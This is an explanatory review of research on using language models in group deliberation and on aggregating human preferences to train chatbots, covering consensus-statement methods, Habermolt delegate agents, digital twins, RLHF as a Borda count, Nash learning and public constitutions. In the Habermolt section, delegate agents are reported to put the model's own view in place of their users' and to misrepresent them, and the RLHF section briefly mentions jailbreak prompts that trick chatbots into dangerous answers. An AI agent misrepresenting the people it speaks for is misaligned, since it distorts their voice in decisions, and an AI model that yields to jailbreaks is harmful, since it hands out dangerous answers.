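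They simulated this with artificial groups of 60 people, whose true ratings they knew. With perfect answers, the most careful version of the procedure left no valid complaints in any of 100 groups. With small errors of every kind, 45 groups had a valid complaint, and with errors twice as large, all 100 did. People's average satisfaction fell much less, from 4.49 to 4.26 and then 3.44. So a slate made with a mediocre model may still represent most people fairly well, but it lacks the fairness guarantee that distinguishes this method from asking the model for a summary.

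The researchers got similar results when they tested PROSE on three sets of 80 patients' reviews of medicines and on 41 people's comments from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE had higher average ratings than four simpler methods on all four datasets, although two of the differences on one dataset were not statistically significant. When the researchers compared PROSE's slates with a sample of other statements, 5 to 19 percent of those statements gave some group a valid complaint.

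GPT-4o supplied all of these ratings, not patients or residents, in response to a longer and more expensive prompt than the one PROSE uses to predict ratings. The two sets of predictions correlated only weakly, even though both came from the same model and were meant to describe the same people. At least one set must therefore predict those people's views poorly.

Errors are more worrying if they tend to affect the same people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 opinions about social questions, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. General-purpose models' judgments of the summaries also agreed only to a limited extent with people's judgments. If a model makes the same mistake when it predicts ratings, it will count members of a minority as satisfied with statements they would reject,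 and the procedure will remove them from the list of people still to be represented. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors, but it can't recover an opinion that someone never wrote down.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a policy of "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the machine's slate alongside statements written by other participants. The group would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough group a valid complaint. This is a good safeguard because it relies on real ratings and works even if the model is badly wrong. However, it can detect only complaints that involve a statement somebody has written, and it reintroduces voting.

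### One statement for everyone

A slate of statements can represent opposing camps without including anything they agree on. Chooi and colleagues instead look for a single common-ground statement, and adapt the proportional veto core to an unlimited supply of texts. In Moulin's version, a coalition's veto power depends on the number of options, so it is undefined when that number is infinite. They assume that texts come from a fixed source, such as a particular language model with a particular prompt, and replace the number of texts in a set with the probability that the next text belongs to it.

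A coalition with a share *t* of the people blocks a text if all its members prefer a set of other texts whose total probability is more than 1 − *t* + ε. If ε is zero, 30 percent of the people can block a text if they all prefer a set of other texts with a total probability of more than 70 percent. Raising ε to 0.05 makes blocking harder, because the set then needs a total probability of more than 75 percent. A text's critical ε is the smallest value at which no coalition can block it, and the closer this is to zero, the better the text is as common ground.

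The small allowance ε is necessary because there may be no perfect text. For example, everybody might prefer each draft in an endless series to the one before. At ε = 0, the whole group could then block any draft in favour of the next. At any ε above zero, some texts always remain unblocked, and together they make up at least a share ε of the supply.

To find such a text, the procedure draws a number of texts from the source, picks a person at random, and removes whichever remaining text that person likes least. It repeats this with another random person until one text is left. The number of texts it needs grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the population. No procedure can do substantially better in the worst case. By the researchers' formula, a 95 percent chance of a text that survives at ε = 0.1 requires about 10,800 texts and as many removals. A sample of 30 would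 probably contain a suitable text, but recognising it is much harder. Nobody will read 10,800 texts to find the worst one, so a language model would have to choose most of the removals on people's behalf, with the same risk of wrong predictions.

### Ninety-nine neutral texts and one insult

An example by Chooi and colleagues shows how the veto rule differs from the Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose its statements. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one text that insults a minority. Everyone regards the neutral texts as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze rule chooses the insult, because it treats the 99 neutral texts much like a single option, which loses to the insult by a few votes. Under the veto rule with ε = 0, a coalition of more than 1 percent of the people can block the insult if its members prefer the neutral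 texts, because those texts make up 99 percent of the supply.

The minority's protection depends on how often the model writes insults. If it wrote them 60 percent of the time, only 40 percent of its texts would be neutral, and a coalition would need more than 60 percent of the people to block an insult. The researchers accept that the model must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using either a model trained specially for the task or one that has not yet been trained to act as a chatbot, since such models seem to be more politically moderate.

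They also suggest drawing a person at random and having the model write from that person's point of view. This favours a united majority. Suppose 60 drivers and 40 cyclists each have one text written for them, and both groups prefer all of their own side's texts to any of the other's. As 60 percent of the people, the drivers can block a text if they prefer more than 40 percent of the texts to it. They prefer their own 60 percent to anything written for a cyclist, so they can block all the cyclists' texts. The cyclists can only influence which of the drivers' texts wins. If they agree on how to rank those texts, they can block roughly the worst two thirds. This gives them some protection, but many cyclists would not call the result common ground.

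The researchers tested the rules on six topics with 100 simulated people at a time. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote a statement for each person and ranked all 100 statements on that person's behalf. Each method of choosing saw only 20 people and 20 statements. These were the average critical values of ε for abortion, where lower is better:

| Method | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
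|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| New text by GPT, given descriptions of the 20 people | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| New text by GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Schulze rule | 0.0108 | – |
| Statement chosen at random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | – |

The veto rule came first, as expected, because the score measures exactly what the rule was designed to achieve. The Schulze rule also did well, so its failure in the example of the insult may be rare. Plurality, under which the statement with the most first places wins, did worse than chance. More importantly, a model that knew only the topic wrote good common ground for a mixed population but very poor common ground for a conservative one, presumably because it assumed a different public from the one in the test. But all of these voters were simulated, so the test can't show whether real conservatives would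 react the same way.

### Fairness in every word

All these methods apply fairness only to finished texts. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Carter Blair and Kate Larson object that this limits people to considering whichever texts the model produces. They apply fairness as the model generates each word.

A language model proposes a few possible next words or pieces of words at each step of writing a statement. Each participant's stand-in, a copy of a model given that person's opinion, estimates how likely the person would be to continue in each way. The possible continuations form a branching tree, and each path through it is a complete statement. A statement's value to a person is the probability that their stand-in would write it.

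The method then finds a lottery over these statements, choosing the probabilities that maximize the product of everyone's expected values. Suppose 60 people value text A at 1 and text B at 0, and 40 people the reverse. The product is largest when A has a 60 percent chance and B a 40 percent chance. If there is also a compromise that everyone values at 0.8, the product is largest when the compromise is certain. Blair and Larson use a known theorem to show that such a lottery is always in the ex-ante core, meaning that no group could take its proportional share of the probability, assign it to other statements, and make some members better off without making any worse off.

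The guarantee covers only statements in the tree, and the full tree is far too large to search. With four choices at each of 50 steps, it has about 10³⁰ paths. Blair and Larson suggest choosing several words at a time, but prove that this can discard the statements everybody likes best, with no limit on how much worse off this leaves the group. A group may also have little use for a lottery over texts. To produce a single statement, Blair and Larson use a search that keeps the few most promising beginnings at each step and looks for the text that best suits the least satisfied person, but they offer no guarantee for the result.

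On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, this search produced statements that fit the worst-served participant much better than the Habermas Machine's own statements did. But Llama 3.1 8B, the model that guided the search, also scored the fit. Such scores correlated fairly weakly with the ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion, though the correlation rose when the model read more of each person's opinion. Blair and Larson advise treating the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

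### What a slate leaves undecided

Unlike a single statement, a slate gives the group several answers, which may contradict one another. A legislature that received the five statements on abortion would know a good deal about public opinion, but it would still have to decide what the law should be. The slate avoids Arrow's theorem because it never ranks the options. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia say their work is at most meant to inform decisions.

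Making a slate is a kind of election in which the statements are the candidates, people's predicted ratings are the ballots, and each winner needs a fixed share of the voters. The size of the slate therefore affects which views are represented. A view that 15 percent of people hold has a claim to its own statement on a slate of seven, but not on a slate of five. PROSE softens this effect by letting a small group have a short statement. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that a slate can satisfy balanced justified representation and still be repetitive, so a large group can fill several places with much the same opinion.

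In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options should have society's consent, a question that falls between choosing one option and describing them all. They consider three reasons to withhold consent: an option has too little support, a minority needs protection from it, or another option is decisively better. For the second reason, they adapt the proportional veto core. If several options pass, the group still has to choose, but only among options it has already agreed to tolerate.

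## AI agents that stand in for the participants

Models that predict people's ratings usually work from what those people have written about the question. A more ambitious proposal is to give each person an AI agent that models their views in general and takes part in discussions for them. Someone with two jobs and small children could then have a say in dozens of decisions without attending a meeting.

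### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents discuss political, social and ethical questions on behalf of their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe the process:

1. The agent interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns about their values in a text called its memory.
2. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those on which its memory seems sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences. A user can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them on that topic.
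3. The agent reads everyone's opinions and may propose a statement for the whole group.
4. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze rule picks the winner.
5. The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement the agent proposed. The site then recalculates the result.

Discussions stay open unless their creator closes them. When a new statement arrives, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it. Once a week, the site emails each user about the action by their agent that a language model picked as most likely to misrepresent them.

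Habermolt runs elections continuously, with agents filling in the ballots, and users may not know that most of these elections are taking place. For a new statement, the site fills in part of an agent's ballot before the agent has considered the statement.

### What the users did

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had revised one. The opinions give some reason to doubt that the other agents represented their users well, though they may have.

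Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649, on a measure where 1 means the same content. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive either. The researchers suspect that the model's own view of a topic comes through in place of the user's. However, only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may already have more distinctive views.

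The few users who corrected their agents often toned down the agents' claims, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". This may be partly because the agents' instructions forbid hedging and presenting both sides. A user with mixed feelings can easily end up with a one-sided representative. Corrections mostly affect future opinions, so if an agent has made the same mistake in 20 discussions, its user has to find and fix each one.

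The researchers compared Habermolt's method with nine other ways of producing a statement, using two language models as judges. Both judges rated Habermolt's winning statements as the most representative of the agents, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 on that measure. One judge rated its statements as unrepresentative of the agents, while the other rated them almost as representative as Habermolt's. No users took part in the comparison, so it can't settle which judge was right.

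### Predicting a group and predicting a person

An agent needs to predict what its user would think of proposals they have never discussed. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), tests such predictions with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices online between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with personal details such as age, education and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of personal details.

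The four best models were right 69 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They usually did better than a rule that assumes left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. All six models were more accurate for left-wing and university-educated volunteers.

The models also helped estimate the whole group's preferences. The choices of 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75 percent. But the model would have made the same predictions for any two volunteers with the same personal details, so the improvement did not depend on knowing anyone individually.

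The models in the Brazilian study, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old. Recent research focuses on digital twins, language models given a detailed record of one person's earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents based on interviews and surveys predicted people's answers to a social survey 86 percent as accurately as those people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Agents given only demographic facts reached 74 percent.

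A larger test had less favorable results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy averaged 75 percent, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The same model scored 73 percent when given no information about the person, and random answers scored 63 percent. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, and it was lower on political questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than the older GPT-4.1.

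An average can be right even if every individual prediction is wrong. Suppose five neighbours want a garden and five want a car park, and each neighbour's agent votes for the option that neighbour doesn't want. Each option still gets five votes.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, which compared twins with people in 12 behavioural experiments. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins. But the twins barely predicted which people would differ from the average for people given the same version of the question (a correlation of 0.003). The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. These twins used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. In a further test that included GPT-5.4, newer models and richer profiles improved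 some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to ask.

Making better use of the records helps somewhat. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) presents a method that learns which earlier answers matter for each new question. With GPT-5.4-nano, another small model, the method raised the share of exactly correct predictions from about 57 to 62 percent. Yet *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that many models still give answers close to those of a typical person. Such answers can keep a model's average error low even if it has learned little about the individual.

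How much these errors matter depends on the decision rule. If a group only needs totals, individual errors can cancel out, provided they don't lean the same way. They may not cancel out in practice, because the twins' average answer differed reliably from people's on 105 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured. Delegation is least reliable under the rules that give each person the most protection, such as consensus, because the result depends on every member. If ten agents each have a 90 percent chance of correctly predicting whether their user would object, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 percent.

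### Language models deliberating among themselves

Even an agent that knows its user well must respond to what the others say. Flechtner ran 1,980 trials with groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The 11 configurations used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, in some cases with and without extended reasoning, and included two that mixed models from different families. In two thirds of the trials the agents discussed the topic for two rounds, and in the rest they only answered a survey twice. Flechtner compared them with human groups:

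| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

The agents were about as respectful as people and justified their views about as well. But their Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well a group's preferences match its concerns, rose less than a third as much as that of human groups, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. It rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on contested ones such as Swiss health care reform. The agents started with about a third of the diversity of human groups, and their views moved slightly apart during discussion, while people's moved closer together.

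Diversity was low partly because most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions. Mixed groups had a diversity score of about 9.5, still half the human figure. In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave agents profiles based on the opinions of real assembly members. This raised their diversity to 27.7, above the human level, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about what to do. In human assemblies, agreement rose on both, but rose more on what to do.

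Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested newer models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended reasoning switched off. Each model played Korean citizens in groups of six, split evenly between two positions. In the main experiment, 35 to 50 percent of the agents changed sides over three rounds. With five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when each agent could see only its own earlier contributions, which suggests that the agents in those groups did little to persuade one another.

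Far fewer agents changed sides when the researchers added a line restating the agent's starting position. Whoever writes an agent's instructions can therefore influence how easily it gives in, much as the weights in repeated averaging determine who moves furthest.

Jang and colleagues also built agents from the survey records of 498 real people in a 2017 Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

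Agents may agree too readily when a question has a right answer. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. Among groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 percent of human groups and 85 percent of agent groups reached full agreement. With extended reasoning, the figure for agents was 96 percent. When Shao disguised the puzzle so that the model could not rely on a familiar answer, 74 percent of the groups with extended reasoning agreed on a wrong answer.

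Discussion among models can still be useful for estimating facts. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), combining the joint answers of small groups of models gave better estimates than combining a much larger number of independent answers, as Navajas and colleagues had found with people. This result provides little evidence about whether models can represent people who disagree about values.

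### Systems that report disagreement

If agents may agree for the wrong reasons, a policymaker might learn more from seeing where they disagree. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to show these disagreements. A language model lists the groups that a policy would affect and gives each one an agent with a social background and a set of values. The agents make proposals and raise objections. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and succeeds if it goes unanswered. The system then reports which proposals survived, which disagreements remain, and how each position looks under different value systems or measures such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

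KITA AI's procedure requires an answer to every objection, as the rough consensus of internet engineers does. But a language model supplies both the objections and the answers, so the result can show what arguments exist but not what would satisfy the people affected. If the model leaves a group off the initial list, no later step can add it. The researchers warn against treating the results as a public consultation.

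Agents with different values may also choose the same option because they run on the same model. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) simulated debates about child welfare and housing in which seven agents ranked three policies. Using a different model for each agent reduced a measure of how concentrated their first choices were, from 71 to 46 percent on child welfare and from 46 to 23 percent on housing. However, Sela used only small models, and more disagreement is not necessarily more realistic, since the agents may disagree about things that people would not.

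### Whether to delegate at all

Voters have too little time to study every proposal, so they choose between parties that bundle many policies. Gudiño-Rosero argues that personal agents could let people take a position on each policy separately. Agents could also speak for people who can't attend meetings because of work, illness or caring duties. Someone who would otherwise have no say might reasonably accept an imperfect agent. But the people with the most to gain may get the worst agents. The models in Brazil were less accurate for volunteers without a university education, and the American twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes.

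The strongest argument against delegation is that deliberation is supposed to change people's minds. Many Republicans who attended America in One Room changed their views on immigration after a weekend of discussion. If they had sent agents to Texas instead, they would have received a summary and probably kept their old opinions. Low and colleagues suggest that Habermolt's users may still change their minds when they read a winning statement, but the site has no way to detect whether this happens.

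Letting the agents change their positions does not solve the problem. An agent that never does so only repeats what its user already thought, but one that responds to a good argument may adopt a position its user would reject, because the user has not heard the argument. The user could review every change, but this would take much of the time the agent was meant to save, and few of Habermolt's users reviewed anything.

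Flechtner recommends using language models as tools that help people deliberate, for example by translating or by raising considerations they may have missed. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes an EU project that simplifies official language for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. It found that at least 92 percent of the sentences in its sample of European Parliament and UN documents needed simplifying. Such tools could help some excluded people take part themselves, but not those who simply lack time. They may also deter some people. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it.

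Predictions of people's views can also help others practise finding agreement. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A language model predicted how strongly each of 90 real interviewees would support every draft. Some students could also listen to the interviewees explain their views in their own voices. These students reported understanding other perspectives better, and their policies acknowledged more of them. But the study was small. Students could also win $50 for the policy with the most predicted support, which gave them a reason to write for the model's predictions as well as for the interviewees.

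## Setting the rules of an AI system from public preferences

A personal agent like Habermolt's speaks for one user, but a single chatbot model has to answer millions of people who disagree about what a good answer is. Some want a verdict on whether a universal basic income would help the economy, for example, while others want the chatbot to set out both sides. Companies deal with such disagreements partly by writing rules for the model and partly by training it on people's judgments. That training combines many judgments into one result, as an election does, even if nobody involved thinks of it that way.

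### How comparisons become a score

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). They fit the scores with the same formula as the Habermas Machine, in which the chance that a rater prefers *y* to another answer *z* is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). The Habermas Machine predicts a particular person's choices, but RLHF uses a single set of scores for everyone, as if raters who disagree were making random errors about the same quality. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from the original model.

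Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people differ, this method ranks answers by their Borda count. The result assumes plenty of comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If an answer's actual share of wins differs from the share the scores predict, raising or lowering its score to close the gap improves the fit, so at the best fit the two shares are equal for every answer. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the answers by how often they actually win. The Borda count produces the same ranking, because it gives an answer one point each time somebody ranks it above another.

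Suppose that 51 people rank three answers A, B, C and 49 people rank them B, C, A:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 102 | 0 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 149 | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 49 | −0.80 |

A would win a majority vote against either B or C, but B gets the highest score. The scores imply that 67 percent of people prefer B to A, but only 49 percent do. B's score is high because everyone prefers B to C, and the same score is also used to compare B with A.

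B is a defensible winner, as in Mackie's similar example of 100 voters. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to pick broadly acceptable answers, and that critics think this favours bland ones. Polis also tends to pick broadly acceptable answers.

C's influence is harder to defend. Without C, A would win 51–49. Everybody ranks B and C next to each other, so C could be just a clumsier version of B. A language model that writes two versions of the same answer can therefore change which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide when two answers count as close.

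Small technical choices can matter as much as the raters' opinions. Developers often replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice, assuming that the minority made a mistake. In this example, A would then win both its comparisons and come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If all 51 falsely said they preferred C to B, A would get 102 points, C 100 and B 98.

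The last stage of training can make a chatbot give one answer almost every time, even if that answer had only a small lead. In the idealised case, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*s* × *r*), where *s* is the strength of the training and *r* is the answer's reward. If the chatbot gave A, B and C equally often at first, it gives B 58 percent of the time when *s* is 1 and 97 percent of the time when *s* is 5. When *s* is 5, nearly all users get B, although 51 percent would rather have A.

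### Overriding a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets more points. Real reward models can violate unanimity. They have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they base their scores on features the answers share.

Suppose a reward model scores answers only by how detailed and how warm they are. Sixty percent of people care mainly about detail and slightly dislike warmth, while the other 40 percent care mainly about warmth and slightly dislike detail. Everyone would like an answer with one more unit of each, because it gives them more of what they mainly care about. The raters compare some pairs of answers that differ only by two units of detail and others that differ only by one unit of warmth. Sixty percent choose the more detailed answer, so the model adds 0.41 for two units of detail, or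 about 0.20 per unit. Sixty percent also choose the colder answer, so the model subtracts 0.41 per unit of warmth. An answer with one more unit of each therefore scores about 0.20 lower, even though everyone would prefer it.

In this example the raters never see the pair on which they all agree. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the failure can occur even if every rater compares every pair. The theorem covers reward models that add up weighted features, and nearly all the usual ways of fitting them. With these methods, the model may also learn a ranking that differs from the majority's, even when majority preferences contain no cycle and the model could reproduce the majority's ranking exactly.

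Ge and colleagues construct a rule that passes both tests, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that fails them less often than the standard method on real and artificial data. According to Halpern and colleagues, other researchers have shown that unanimity can also fail with more complex reward models. These theorems show that such failures are possible but don't establish how often they occur. Raters are rarely unanimous, but a method that can override a unanimous preference may also override one that 95 percent of people share.

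### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

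An even split in comparisons can hide a large difference in how much people care. Suppose a fifth of the students are poor. Information about the grant is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while a paragraph about campus life is worth 0.1 to the others and nothing to the poor students. People usually choose what they value more, with a probability given by the formula that reward models use, but with the difference in scores replaced by β times the difference in value. If β is 5, poor students choose the grant information 99 percent of the time, and the others choose campus life 62 percent of the time. Each answer then wins about half of all comparisons, but the grant information is worth 0.20 to the average student and the campus life paragraph 0.08.

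If each student makes one anonymous comparison, no method can tell which answer is worth more, because the same data would appear if the two answers swapped places. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this kind of example to study how much value a training method can lose. They define distortion as the highest average value the method could have achieved divided by the average value it does achieve, in the worst case. With many possible answers, every method has a distortion of at least

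(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about twice this minimum. It can grow exponentially with β once the chatbot has to stay close to the original model. This can happen if most of the comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. The scores then fit those comparisons at the expense of the others, and the chatbot has to choose between answers whose scores are unreliable.

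Asking each person for more information would help. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what kinds of people there are and the proportion of each.

Developers can cause the same problem by combining raters' answers to different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the dangerous answer above the safe one 4 percent of the time, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. With both kinds of data, the figure rose to 25 percent. The researchers also trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged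 answers by the bottom of that range. This reduced the figure to 13 percent and made the model only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The method works like a soft veto, because an answer that some raters strongly reject scores badly even if others love it.

### Training towards a lottery

Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, compares answers instead of scoring them. It looks for a way of answering that people would prefer to any other at least half the time. Developers approximate this by training a model against earlier versions of itself. In the ideal case, the result is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible answers that no other set beats on average. In the neighbours' cycle, the maximal lottery gives the garden, the workshop and the car park a one-third chance each.

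Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, and that it keeps this guarantee when the model has to stay close to the original. This is a strong argument for using Nash learning when developers know little about their users. But *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that it always gives the same answer when a majority prefers that answer to each alternative. In the example with 51 and 49 people, it always gives A, the answer the 49 like least. Nash learning returns to majority rule, which is how it removes the influence of clumsy copies of B.

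*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that any voting rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must give all authority to a single rater. This is correct, but developers can give up one of those conditions instead. RLHF in its ideal form gives up independence, since its ranking of A and B depends on a third option, C. Maximal lotteries fall outside the theorem because they use chance. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Arrow's result led to a large literature on weakening his conditions. The theorem therefore still allows developers to train a model on conflicting preferences, but they have to choose which condition to give up. At present they mostly make this choice by picking a formula for other reasons.

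### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Raters usually see only one pair of answers at a time, so they never state a general rule. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a constitution, a written set of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the public helped write one.

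In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to use Polis to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. The participants were chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers then selected statements based on the votes, grouped similar ones, rewrote them by hand as principles and trained a model on those principles.

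*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that the public's constitution emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than Anthropic's own. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's version and was about as good at language and mathematics, which suggests that public input need not make a model worse. But *C3AI* observes that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow each principle, so it is hard to trace the lower bias to anything the public asked for.

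*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process was a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The researchers also had considerable influence, since they turned the statements that participants wrote and voted on into principles.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore says that a small internal team wrote it after consulting the model and a few outside experts, but not Claude's tens of millions of users. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* accepts that the work was serious, but objects that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that companies design their models to work everywhere, which leaves them "fully accountable nowhere". It proposes that democratic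 states develop their own models, with constitutions that the public helps to draft, test and revise repeatedly.

These objections are about who has the right to decide, so a better-written document would not answer them. A small team does have a practical advantage, because it can write a coherent document and explain how its parts fit together, while a list of popular statements may contain contradictions. But a company could have a small team write the drafts and still let the public choose between them or reject a principle.

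### OpenAI's survey and the CoVal data

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in a document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices, without having read the Spec. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time on average. Agreement was high on topics such as honesty and fairness. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

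The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules, and OpenAI warns that another model might interpret them differently. OpenAI had also trained the model it used on human preference data, which may have made it agree with people more often than the text of the Spec alone would justify.

OpenAI used two methods to find changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the predicted rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked them against participants' explanations. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing some and rejecting others. The survey is therefore a consultation in which the company keeps a veto. Some veto is reasonable, because people who judge one conversation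 at a time can't see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, so they had no way to object if it misread them.

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released more of the data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and some of them conflict. On universal basic income, one criterion is that the answer takes a clear, one-sided position, and another is that it gives arguments on both sides. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen for their high average ratings. For universal basic income, it includes giving both sides but not taking a clear position. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that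 the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

CoVal is easier to examine than a reward model because anyone can read its criteria and see which ones are missing, but it still combines people's views by formula. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average rating that only its author rated. Participants never saw the criteria that others had added, so they could not rate them.

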